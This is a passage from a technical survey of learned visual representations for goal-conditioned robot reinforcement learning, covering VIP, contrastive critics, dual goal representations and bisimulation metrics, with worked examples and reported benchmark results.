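AC-State learns a description of the scene, but an agent with a goal image also needs a measure of progress. Islam, Zang and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called DGRL in *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned RL*. DGRL divides the embeddings of the current image and the goal image into segments, then replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a learned list of codes. The reward is the fraction of segments whose codes match, so 12 matches out of 16 give a reward of 0.75.

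In small mazes seen as images, an agent trained on a few goals with this method learned faster than one that compared continuous embeddings, and it was better at reaching four goals it had not trained on. In a simulated task of moving a puck with a robot arm, using 8 or 16 segments improved on an existing method, but using 4 failed. These tests did not add visual distractors.

Turning an embedding into codes doesn't in itself remove a distractor. Islam and colleagues trained an autoencoder with eight codes on about six hours of robot arm images (14,000 samples), taken while a television played and lights flashed nearby. Changing one code turned a lamp in the rebuilt image orange, and changing another made the arm point left. The codes had separated the lamp from the arm but still represented both. If the goal reward used these codes, a lamp of the wrong colour would reduce the reward by an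 eighth even with the arm in the right place.

When Islam and colleagues trained the codes with a multi-step inverse model instead, the embedding almost perfectly predicted which of nine positions the arm was in. Because the television and lights changed over time, they checked for leftover background by testing whether the embedding also predicted when each image was taken. An additional limit on the information in the embedding helped remove this noise. The experiment did not test whether the arm could reach a goal image.

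### Action prediction in 2026

Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder with a one-step inverse model and a second network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action. Training only to predict embeddings can make the encoder collapse, because a constant embedding is perfectly predictable. The inverse model rules this out because it has to predict the action, and identical embeddings carry no information about what the agent did.

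In one test, the agent controlled a dot on a white background while another dot moved at random. The embedding had 64 dimensions but used only two, the number needed for the controlled dot's position. Ivashkov and colleagues explain that the random dot doesn't help to predict the action and makes the next embedding harder to predict, so including it only raises the loss. This explanation depends on the dot being unpredictable. Diamonds on a fixed path would add little to the prediction error, so leaving them out would lower the loss much less. Unlike AC-State, the method also doesn't explicitly limit how much information the embedding holds.

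They then used the embedding to plan towards goal images, choosing actions whose predicted result lay closest to the goal's embedding. On a simulated task of moving a cube, the method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% for a method that prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings towards a normal distribution. On three simpler tasks, the two methods performed about equally well. None of these tests added distractors. Ivashkov and colleagues warn that the encoder could also keep distractors that the agent doesn't control if those distractors are correlated with its actions in the training data.

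### The second mug remains

Action prediction removes exogenous distractors but not those the arm can control. Lamb and colleagues define the control-endogenous state to include any object on the table that the arm can manipulate, such as the second mug.

The objective rewards the encoder for recording the second mug. Suppose the arm moves right, knocks that mug and returns to where it started. The arm's final position doesn't reveal the first action, but the mug's new position does. When Ivashkov and colleagues gave the agent separate control of two dots, the embedding recorded both dots in four dimensions. If one dot's position in a goal image were irrelevant, the goal distance would still depend on it.

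Movable objects also make AC-State harder to apply. An arm and two mugs, each with nine possible positions, can be arranged in up to 729 ways, and Lamb and colleagues say that their assumption of a finite state makes problems with multiple objects infeasible.

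## VIP and the distance to a goal image as a reward

An inverse model needs a record of the agent's actions, which ordinary video lacks. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an encoder on video alone, using clips of people doing everyday tasks. Their method, VIP, aims to make the distance between the embeddings of a frame and a later frame reflect how many steps separate them. A robot can then use the distance between the embeddings of its current view and a goal image as a reward that measures its progress on a new task.

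### Learning values from video without actions

VIP builds on the value function V(o; g), the total reward an agent can expect if it starts from observation o and heads for goal g. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal, and 0 there. Later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ = 0.98 per step, so the value is about −9.1 for a goal 10 steps away and −43.4 for one 100 steps away, and it never falls below −50.

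Ma and colleagues treat the person in the video as the agent. They start from the problem of finding the policy π with the highest total reward, minus a penalty for departing from what the videos show:

max_π E[Σ γ^t r(o_t, g)] − KL(d^π ‖ d^D)

Here d^π and d^D describe how often each pair of observation and action occurs under the policy and in the videos, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ. This problem can't be solved directly because the videos don't record actions.

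But the problem has a dual, an equivalent problem with different unknowns. A policy's visits have to be consistent with each other, since the agent can only be in a situation if it started there or arrived from another one. The dual replaces this constraint with one number per situation, and these numbers form a value function:

min_V (1 − γ) E[V(o₀; g)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g))]

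where o₀ is the first frame of a clip, and o and o′ are consecutive frames. An action now matters only through the frame that follows it, and the video shows that frame. This assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation.

VIP doesn't train a separate network for V. It sets V(o; g) = −d(o), where d(o) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ is the distance between the embeddings of the frame and the goal. After some rearrangement and an approximation, the encoder φ minimises

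L = (1 − γ) E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))]

This follows the paper's code. Its printed equation reverses the signs of the two distances in the exponent.

The term with o₀ pulls the clip's first frame towards its last, which is the goal frame. The logarithm pushes each frame o away from the goal and pulls its successor o′ towards it, so it favours a distance that falls by about one at every step. For example, if the distance stays at 3 between two frames, the exponent is 1 + 2.94 − 3 = 0.94. If it falls from 4.5 to 3, the exponent is −0.56. The exponential gives the first pair about 4.5 times as much weight as the second, so training focuses on the parts of a clip where the distance isn't falling.

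A single-camera TCN does almost the reverse of VIP. It pulls together frames that are close in time and pushes apart frames that are not. Ma and colleagues trained both methods on 100 demonstrations of opening a simulated door, using two-dimensional embeddings. VIP's distance to the last frame fell smoothly, while TCN's had many local minima.

Like TCN's, this loss doesn't separate the task from whatever else changes during a clip, and an encoder can represent a second, motionless mug without increasing the loss. The training videos come from Ego4D, which was filmed with wearable cameras, so camera movement could help the encoder tell how close a frame is to the end of the clip. VIP also adds a few pairs of frames from other clips, which the loss pushes slightly away from the goal. An encoder could do this by representing the room.

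### A reward for each step

Once the encoder is trained, the reward for a step is the amount by which the distance falls:

R = d(o_t) − d(o_{t+1})

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a tray, and the distances are as follows.

| Frame | What the robot has done | Distance to goal image | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arm at rest | 10.0 | |
| 1 | Gripper above the mug | 8.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | Gripper closed on the mug | 7.0 | +1.5 |
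| 3 | Mug lifted, partly hidden by the gripper | 7.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | Mug above the tray | 4.0 | +3.8 |
| 5 | Mug on the tray | 1.0 | +3.0 |

Lifting the mug is necessary, but it makes the scene look less like the goal image and earns a negative reward. An agent that considers only the next step would leave the mug on the table, but one that plans two steps ahead would lift it, because frames 3 and 4 together earn 3.0. The rewards add up to 9.0, the difference between the first and last distances, regardless of the route. The remaining distance of 1.0 could come from the second mug not being where it is in the goal image, in which case the robot could earn more by moving it.

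Ma and colleagues prove that the distance to the goal image falls at every step of an optimal path if it equals the optimal value function exactly. A trained encoder's distance only approximates that function. In their recordings of a real robot doing its tasks, the distance rose in 24% of steps with VIP, 32% with R3M, 37% with a network trained to classify photographs and 44% with CLIP. R3M is a 2022 encoder that learned from the same Ego4D clips, using contrastive learning over time and text descriptions. CLIP learned to match images with captions.

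A rise in distance can also be informative. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combined VIP's loss with CLIP's matching of images and text. In unfamiliar videos of people and robots, the distance to the last frame, used as the goal image, generally fell as the video progressed. In one video it rose briefly when the robot lifted a hat higher than necessary. LIV's results with image goals consist of such curves, while its planning tests use goals described in sentences.

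### VIP, R3M and CLIP as reward functions

Ma and colleagues tested VIP in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks, each seen from three cameras. At every step, a planner tried 32 sequences of 12 actions in the simulator and favoured those whose last frame was closest to the goal image. The planner succeeded in about 30% of the tasks with VIP, and did substantially worse with R3M, CLIP and two encoders trained on photographs. When the arm started further from the object, the planner made real progress only with VIP.

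When the planner tried more sequences, VIP's success rate rose to 44%, but the success rates of R3M and one of the photograph encoders often fell. Their distances apparently had low points where the task wasn't finished, and the larger search found these points more often. Two other standard methods trained on the same Ego4D clips also gave poor rewards, so VIP's advantage didn't come from its data.

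On a real robot, Ma and colleagues compared VIP only with R3M. They recorded about 20 demonstrations of each task and trained a policy to imitate them in two ways. Plain imitation weights every recorded action equally, while weighted imitation weights each action by exp(τR), where τ is usually 0.1. In the mug example, moving the mug above the tray would get a weight of 1.46 and lifting it 0.92. The table gives success rates over ten attempts.

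| Task | VIP, plain | VIP, weighted | R3M, plain | R3M, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 10% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Because the encoder stays the same, the gain from weighting measures what the reward adds. R3M's reward raised success on the drawer task by 70 points, compared with 50 for VIP's, but did not help with the melon or the towel. Policies based on R3M never succeeded at those two tasks even with plain imitation, so the encoder may have been part of the problem.

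### Why a good encoder can be a poor ruler

Ma and colleagues also tested the encoders on 12 simulated imitation tasks, where each encoder only supplied the policy's input. R3M had the highest success rate at 55.9%, followed by VIP at 53.6%, while CLIP reached 44.3%. R3M was therefore slightly better than VIP as an encoder, though much worse as a reward.

A policy has a trained network on top of the embedding, which can learn from demonstrations to ignore the numbers that don't matter. A distance weights every number equally. Suppose an embedding has one number for the mug's position, which differs from the goal by 1, and one for brightness, which differs by 5. The distance is √(1 + 25) ≈ 5.10. Putting the mug in the right place reduces it to 5, for a reward of 0.10. If a passing cloud instead reduces the brightness difference from 5 to 4.9, the distance falls to 5.00, which earns almost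 the same reward.

Even a constant mismatch with the goal image weakens the signal from the task. In the example, placing the mug earns a reward of 0.10, but it would earn 1 if the brightness matched the goal image. With squared distances, as in the pixel example, a constant difference cancels when one distance is subtracted from the next. It doesn't cancel in VIP, because VIP's distance includes a square root.

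An encoder's training also affects what its distances measure. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (2025) points out that distances from encoders trained on still images reflect perceptual similarity and do not account for time. R3M learned from video, but its training includes a score that rises with the time between two frames, and frames further apart usually look more different. In the LIV study, Ma and colleagues used this score to plan in the simulated kitchen, with sentences as goals. Planning succeeded 8.8% of the time with the correct sentence and 12.1% with a random one, so the score seems to have rewarded any visible change, whether or not it served the goal.

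Another option is to train the measure of distance to the goal. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a small network on top of fixed image features to rank scenes in the same order as a known reward, given a text description of the goal.

### Tests with changed backgrounds

Neither VIP nor LIV was tested with clutter, a changed background or a distractor in the goal image. In VIP's simulated tasks, the goal image was the last frame of a demonstration in the same kitchen. On the real robot, the goal was the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames, all recorded at the same table. Ma and colleagues list the lack of goals from other settings as a limitation.

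*Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) compared pixel distance with distance between embeddings from DINO, an encoder trained on unlabeled photographs. It randomly altered the backgrounds of two simulated tasks and counted how often a robot had to replan before it succeeded. DINO distance worked better for opening a box but worse for sliding a brick. The paper suggests that DINO may discard fine spatial detail that sliding requires, and it reports that masking out the background helped.

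*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a reward learned from video-model embeddings still worked when the lighting or appearance changed and when a moving video played in the background. That reward comes from human judgements of clips, so it doesn't require the scene to match a goal image.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, argue that rewards computed from generic visual features can respond to camera shifts, lighting and background. Their method trains one encoder to capture what a task description leaves out, then a second encoder to recover from the video what the description supplied. The reward uses only the second encoder. Adding this reward to the environment's own raised average success on 12 simulated tasks from 56.8% to 94.3%. The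 best competing learned reward reached 65.2%. The comparison did not include VIP.

### Matching the arm instead of the cloth

In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) compared VIP's reward with their own on a real robot. Their reward predicts how points on the relevant objects should move and checks whether they move that way. They first trained a policy on 10 demonstrations of each task, then let it practise for 100 attempts with one of the two rewards. The table gives average success over three training runs, with 20 test attempts each.

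| Task | Before practice | After practice with VIP | After practice with motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. The goal image for the cloth showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one run, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper straight to the opposite one and stop there, leaving the cloth unfolded. When the robot missed the microwave's handle but still pulled back, VIP gave it some reward.

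The arm was a distractor in these goal images, and the robot could control it completely. Matching the arm's position reduced the distance and was easier than folding the cloth. Training on video of human hands may have contributed, since a hand's position is a good sign of how far a task has progressed. Verghese and Atkeson also note that training videos mostly show successful attempts, which does little to teach an encoder to distinguish making the motions of a task from completing it.

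The comparison favours their method in one respect, because they trained it separately for each task, while VIP is a single model for many tasks. VIP's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 32 points on the microwave task. In simulation, where the robot had 300,000 practice steps instead of about 15,000, VIP matched a hand-designed reward at opening a cabinet but learned more slowly than the motion reward at opening a microwave. More practice may therefore make up for some of VIP's errors.

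*Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) builds on VIP's approach by taking rewards from the encoder of a robot's existing policy, and *VLD* (2025) tries VIP's loss as one way to learn distances for navigation. The motion reward avoids the arm problem by using a detector to find the relevant objects in advance, but a detector that searches by name could pick out the second mug along with the first.

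## Dual goal representations: describing a goal by how long it takes to reach

VIP's reward compares two images, so any difference that the encoder records affects it. Dual goal representations, which Park and colleagues proposed in October 2025, instead describe a goal by how many steps the agent needs to reach it from each possible situation. A background lamp that doesn't change those step counts doesn't affect the description. An earlier method, contrastive reinforcement learning, already gave the goal its own vector and scored actions against it.

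### What a contrastive critic estimates

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic, which is a network that scores actions, using contrast over time. The critic is an inner product, meaning that it multiplies the matching entries of two embeddings and adds up the results:

f(s, a, g) = ψ(s, a) · φ(g)

One embedding describes the current state and an action, and the other describes the goal. Like the classifier in the two-bit example, the critic learns to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. In a real pair, g comes from later in the same recording, on average about 100 steps later if the discount factor γ is 0.99. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the best possible critic is

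f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

where p(g | s, a) is how often the agent is at g after taking action a, with the near future counting for more, and p(g) is how often g occurs overall. For example, suppose g makes up 2% of all observations, but 8% of those that follow a push to the right and 2% of those that follow a push to the left. The critic gives the right push log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the left push log 1 = 0. Since p(g) is the same for every action, choosing the action with the highest score means choosing the one most likely to lead to the goal.

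The formula also shows how a distractor in the goal image affects the critic's score. If a lamp is on or off at random in every frame, the probability of the lamp's state appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. But if the lamp stays on throughout half of the recordings and off throughout the rest, a goal image with the lamp in the other state never follows the current scene. The ideal critic then scores every action at minus infinity, which gives the policy no guidance. A real network would give some finite score, but nothing in its training makes that score useful for choosing actions.

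Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks with camera images. It was the only method tested that made any progress at pushing a puck to a target and at moving an object between bins. When the camera followed the robot's hand instead of staying still, success at pushing fell from 75% to about 35%, partly because a wall blocked the view of the puck at the start. The main tests added no distractors. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) replaces the inner product with a distance between the two embeddings, but still uses the critic to estimate value.

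The critic reflects the behaviour in the data, averaged over the many goals the agent was pursuing. If the agent usually wandered before reaching g, then g looks far away even when a short route exists.

### A goal as a list of distances

The dual representation of a goal g is the list of optimal temporal distances d*(s, g) from every state s. Each distance is the number of steps that the best possible agent needs to get from s to g. For example, in a corridor of four cells where the agent can move left, move right or wait, the last cell has the representation (3, 2, 1, 0) and the second cell has (1, 0, 1, 2).

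A robot has far too many states to list, so Park and colleagues approximate the list with a learned value function, V(s, g) = ψ(s) · φ(g). They train it on a fixed set of recordings, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal. Unlike VIP's videos, the recordings include actions. A second network estimates the value of each recorded action, and they train V to match these estimates, using a loss that penalises guessing too low more than guessing too high (nine times as heavily on the navigation tasks). This pushes V towards the value of the best actions in the data rather than the average ones.

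After training, the goal half φ(g) serves as the goal's representation. Two goals with similar vectors are about equally far from any given state. VIP's value function instead uses a distance between embeddings, which is the same in both directions, even though knocking a mug off a table takes fewer steps than putting it back. When Park and colleagues tried a symmetric distance in their own method, average success on 13 tasks fell from 42% to 38%.

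The policy receives φ(g) in place of the goal, along with the current observation. It normally learns from a separate value function that takes φ(g) as an input. When Park and colleagues extracted the policy directly from ψ(s) · φ(g), it did worse on five of six tasks. They suggest that an inner product is flexible enough to describe goals but not to control a body. For instance, a location is enough to describe where a robot should go in a maze, but walking there requires knowing all its joint angles.

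Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) use the inner product more directly in *Dual Advantage Fields*. When the agent moves from s to s′, the value changes by φ(g) · (ψ(s′) − ψ(s)), so φ(g) is the direction in which the state embedding should move. They train a network to predict how each action changes the state embedding, and favour actions whose predicted effect points along φ(g). In a cube-moving task, this pointed the gripper towards the cube before the grasp, while a competing method pointed it towards the cube's final position.

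### What the theorems guarantee

Park and colleagues prove that, for any goal, there is an optimal policy that needs only the current state and the exact list of distances. The proof constructs a policy that looks up the distance from the state each action leads to, then chooses the action with the highest expected value of γ^distance. In the corridor, suppose the agent is in the second cell and the goal's list is (3, 2, 1, 0). Moving right leads to an entry of 1 and moving left to an entry of 3. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.990 and 0.970, so the agent moves right. The proof assumes a finite or countable set of states and actions, which Park and colleagues say is only for simplicity.

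The second theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the dual representation ignores noise. It assumes that each observation comes from a hidden state, such as the true positions of the arm and the objects, and that no two hidden states can produce the same observation. The agent's actions affect the next hidden state, while noise such as lighting affects only how that state looks. It also assumes that the agent gets its reward for reaching the goal's hidden state, whatever the observation looks like. Under these conditions, two goal images of the same hidden state have exactly the same dual representation.

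The proof is short because most of it follows from the last assumption. If reaching either image earns the same reward, the two goals are the same task, so every state is equally far from both. The result depends on someone first deciding what earns the reward, as does bisimulation, which compares states by their rewards and by where they lead.

The theorem covers only the goal. The policy still receives the current observation, including any lamp or television, and has to learn to ignore them.

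### A corridor with a lamp

Suppose a lamp in the corridor flips between on and off at every step, whatever the agent does. The goal image shows the agent in the fourth cell with the lamp on. The table gives the distance to this goal from each cell, first with a reward that ignores the lamp and then with one that requires an exact match.

| Reward | Lamp now | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
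| Ignores the lamp | On or off | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match | On | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Exact match | Off | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the match must be exact, the agent has to be in the fourth cell while the lamp is on. If the lamp is off at the start, it will be on after three steps, when the agent reaches the fourth cell. If the lamp is on at the start, it will be off after three steps, and the agent has to wait one more step. A goal image with the lamp off would swap the last two rows. The two goal images would therefore have different dual representations, even though the user wants the same thing from both.

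The lamp's next state follows from its current one, so it differs from the noise the theorem describes. The proof still applies because it needs only a reward that ignores the lamp. The first row shows the result.

The practical algorithm uses the exact-match reward because the data doesn't contain the hidden states. It takes goals from the recordings and rewards the agent only when the current observation is the goal observation. This does little harm in the corridor, where the agent walks to the right place and waits for a match. But if the television never showed the same picture twice, no later frame would match the goal image. With γ = 0.99, the exact value would then be −100 from every state, which gives the agent no direction.

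A trained network only approximates these values, and it might treat similar frames as the same. As with Misra and colleagues' diamonds, the network would probably store a distractor that follows a fixed path, because that helps predict how many steps remain, but not one that changes at random in every frame.

### A cup that the user does not care about

In a variant of this example, the lamp is replaced with a cup that the agent can pick up or put down in one step. The agent and the cup both start in the first cell, and the user cares only that the agent ends up in the fourth. If the goal image shows the cup still in the first cell, the distance is 3. If it shows the cup in the fourth cell, the distance is 5, because the agent has to pick up the cup, carry it for three steps and put it down. If the cup starts in the fourth cell but the image shows it in the first, the distance is 11, because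 the agent has to fetch the cup, carry it back to the first cell and return to the fourth.

The noise theorem doesn't apply to the cup's position because, as in AC-State, anything the agent can move belongs to the hidden state. Images with the cup in different places therefore show different hidden states. The sufficiency theorem requires the representation to keep the cup's position, because an agent that has to match the whole hidden state needs to know where the cup should go.

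If the reward ignored the cup, the argument in the proof would apply again, and all goal images with the agent in the fourth cell would have the same representation. The cup could still affect the distances in the list. For example, if it blocked the corridor, the distances from states behind it would be longer, whichever goal image the user supplied. Dual representations can therefore ignore the cup in the goal while accounting for it in the scene, but only if the reward ignores the cup.

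Even with the wrong reward, the dual representation weights the cup by the number of steps needed to move it, whereas a pixel distance weights it by the area it covers. An irrelevant object that can quickly be put in place therefore changes temporal distances only slightly, but one at the far end of a building can dominate them.

### Results on pixel and state tasks

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of simulated tasks for agents that learn to reach goals from fixed recordings, without practising. Park and colleagues tested dual representations on 20 of these tasks, which involve walking robots in mazes and an arm that moves cubes, rearranges objects or solves button puzzles. The observations are numbers, such as positions and joint angles, in 13 tasks and 64-by-64-pixel images in the other seven.

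The experiments combined each representation with three ways of learning a policy on 13 state-based tasks. With GCIVL, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that raise the value, average success was 41% with dual representations and 34% with the original goal. With contrastive reinforcement learning, it was 39% and 33%. With plain imitation, it was 23% and 20%, and a contrastive goal representation called TRA also reached 23%. The gains were largest on tasks with cubes. GCIVL's success rate rose from 35% to 60% on the two-cube task, but fell from 47% to 31% on a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a ball.

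A version of VIP trained on the same data averaged only 9% with GCIVL. It was used to describe the goal to the policy, not to provide the reward, so the result is weak evidence about how well VIP works in its usual role.

The table gives success rates on the image tasks, all with GCIVL. The last column shows the best result for each task among four other learned representations, including VIP.

| Image task | Original goal image | Dual representation | Best of the other four |
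|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 66% | 78% | 48% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 26% | 40% | 13% |
| One cube | 53% | 58% | 39% |
| Two cubes | 9% | 9% | 3% |
| Rearranging everyday objects | 25% | 26% | 15% |
| Button puzzle, 3 by 3 | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| Button puzzle, 4 by 4 | 65% | 0% | 0% |

The dual representation was better than the original image in the mazes and roughly equal to it on two of the manipulation tasks. But the original image had a higher average over all seven tasks (38% compared with 30%) because it did better on the puzzles.

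Park and colleagues attribute the puzzle failures to how the network receives the goal. A policy given the original goal image can stack it with the current view and compare the two pixel by pixel from the first layer. A policy given φ(g) has to process the goal and the current view separately. When the researchers made the policy process the original goal image separately too, it also scored 0% on both puzzles. Compressing the goal image to a vector can remove distractors, but it also prevents this direct comparison.

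They suggest letting the representation depend on the current state as well as the goal. Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, point out that if such a representation records only the distance from the current state to the goal, it can make goals that need opposite actions look the same. From the second cell of the corridor, for example, the first and third cells are both one step away. The full dual representation distinguishes them, as (0, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 0, 1). In Hyeon and colleagues' tests with cubes, policies did much better when the goal representation was learned along with the actions than when it was trained only to predict value, even though the value estimates were reliable.

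To test robustness, Park and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the goals at test time in three environments. Success rates fell less with dual representations than with the original goals. But none of their tests put an irrelevant object, such as a lamp or a cup, in the goal. Such an object would change one part of the goal a lot, whereas Gaussian noise changes every part slightly, including the parts that matter.

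### Does a better description of the goal help?

A learned φ(g) only approximates the true distances, so better training might improve the policy. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by using exact distances instead, which a computer can calculate in a maze by finding the shortest path between any two cells. In five of the state-based maze tasks, the goal was represented by its exact distances from up to 256 landmark positions.

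The exact distances were clearly better than the learned representation in two of nine comparisons, clearly worse in one, and not detectably different in six. Sakib and colleagues then corrupted the distances, until the furthest goals appeared in reverse order. In the large maze with the four-legged robot, none of the 16 corrupted versions changed success by more than 7.6 points. Finally, they replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each maze cell. The table shows results for the same maze with GCIVL.

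| What the policy receives | Success |
|---|---|
| Original goal | 15.7% |
| Learned dual representation of the goal | 32.2% |
| Exact distances to the goal | 30.0% |
| Random code for the goal's cell | 31.9% |
| Random code for the robot's own cell | 71.5% |
| Learned dual representation, plus waves of the robot's own position | 83.9% |

The "waves" in the last row are sines and cosines of the robot's coordinates, which make nearby positions easier for the network to tell apart and don't require a map of the maze. Using them raised success to 71.0% even with the original goal. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the description of the robot's current state, not the goal, limits performance in these tasks.

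Irrelevant content in the goal may still hurt performance. The exact distances, the corrupted distances and the random codes all depend only on the maze cell that contains the goal, so they leave out the robot's pose in the goal. Like the cup, the pose is under the robot's control but irrelevant to the task, which is to reach a location. All of these representations scored about twice as high as the original goal, which includes the pose. This is consistent with a benefit from discarding irrelevant content, but the study didn't test that separately. It found only that, once a code identifies the right cell, the accuracy of its distances adds little.

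Accuracy did matter when Sakib and colleagues used cross-attention, which lets the network use the current state to select parts of the goal's representation. Success with exact distances rose from 30.0% to 63.2%, while the learned representation gained only about four points. Part of the larger gain may have come from a better description of the robot's position, since cross-attention added little when the policy already had a code for that position.

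The study's tests of goal quality cover only mazes with numerical observations. Cross-attention didn't help on the two manipulation tasks in the study, which included no tests with images. The results therefore leave open what happens on the cube tasks, where Park and colleagues found some of their largest gains, and when a robot sees a lamp or a second mug through its camera.

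## Goal-conditioned bisimulation: treating situations as equal when they behave alike

Unlike dual representations, which compare goals, bisimulation compares states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads to states that are also bisimilar. The definition doesn't include appearance, so two kitchens with different wallpaper can count as the same state.

### The bisimulation metric

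Under this definition, a tiny difference in reward is enough to separate two states. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance. Most learned methods use the on-policy version, which compares two states under the agent's own policy π:

d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ W(P₁, P₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected rewards for the next step, P₁ and P₂ are the distributions of the next state, and γ is the discount factor. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The distance moved is measured with d, so the definition is recursive.

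Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 per step until the mug is on the tray and 0 afterwards, with γ = 0.9. From a state two steps from the goal, the rewards are −1, −1, 0, 0 and so on. From a state three steps away, they are −1, −1, −1, 0 and so on. The sequences differ only at the third step, by 1, and that difference is discounted twice, so the distance between the states is 0.9² = 0.81. If both states are two steps from the goal and only the wallpaper differs, the reward sequences are identical and the distance is 0.

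The original metric takes the largest difference over all actions. This is impractical when actions are continuous, and it counts differences that only appear after a bad action. For example, the second mug's position would matter slightly even if the reward didn't depend on that mug, because some actions would knock it into the first one. The second mug doesn't affect the on-policy metric as long as the reward doesn't depend on it and the policy neither touches it nor reacts to it. AC-State keeps information about the second mug even then, because the arm can move it.

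The condition on the policy also applies to exogenous distractors. If the robot hesitates whenever the television is on, the television delays the reward and affects the metric. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* points out that even an optimal policy doesn't guarantee that the on-policy metric ignores noise. For instance, the television might determine which of two equally good routes the robot takes, and the robot might earn rewards at different times on each route.

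### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control, or DBC, which trains an encoder so that distances between embeddings match the on-policy metric. For two recorded steps with embeddings z₁ and z₂ and actions a₁ and a₂, the loss is

L = (‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ − |r₁ − r₂| − γ W₂(P̂(z₁, a₁), P̂(z₂, a₂)))²

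where ‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two vectors. P̂ is a learned model that predicts the next embedding as a normal distribution, and W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for such distributions.

In the mug example, suppose the encoder places the state with two steps left 0.5 away from the state with three steps left. Their rewards are equal, and their next states have one and two steps left. If the model predicts embeddings 0.9 apart for these next states and the discount factor is 0.9, the target distance is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The loss is (0.5 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.10, and training pushes the two embeddings apart. Training updates the policy, the encoder and the prediction model in turn.

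Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. A reconstruction-based method generally did best with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the alternatives when natural videos played in the background. In a simulated highway task, the agent had to drive as far as possible without hitting other vehicles. DBC averaged 179 metres, compared with 123 for SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and 107 for DeepMDP, which learns by predicting rewards and its own next embedding. However, DBC's crashes were more severe than DeepMDP's, and the learning curves for the driving task come from only three training runs.

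According to Zhang and colleagues, the embedding should keep the factors that influence present or future reward and ignore everything else, whether or not the agent could move it. An embedding learned for walking should therefore transfer to running but not to picking up objects, because it will have ignored the objects.

### Comparing tasks instead of states

DBC works with a single reward function, whereas an agent that takes goal images has a different reward for each goal. Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the metric to pairs of a state and a goal:

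d(s₁, g₁; s₂, g₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ W(P₁, P₂)

Each reward now depends on the pair's own goal. The arithmetic is the same as before, so the distance between a pair two steps from its goal and a pair three steps from a different goal is 0.81. The distance between two pairs with the same number of steps left is 0, whatever the rooms look like.

The method, called GCB, trains two encoders. The first, φ(s, g), embeds a pair, and its loss is like DBC's except that it takes the next state from the recordings and doesn't use a prediction model. The second, ψ(s), embeds a single image, and training makes differences between images match the embedding of the pair:

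ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)

The last term is the embedding of a finished task, where the state is already the goal. If the distances are exact and the reward is −1 per step, a pair two steps from its goal has a distance of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to the finished task, and a pair three steps away has a distance of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. This distance could therefore be used to measure how far a state is from its goal.

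If s_a and g_a show a drawer before and after someone closes it, adding φ(s_a, g_a) to the current room's embedding ψ(s) should give roughly the embedding of that room with its own drawer closed. The user can then specify a task with a pair of images from another room, without a goal image of the current one.

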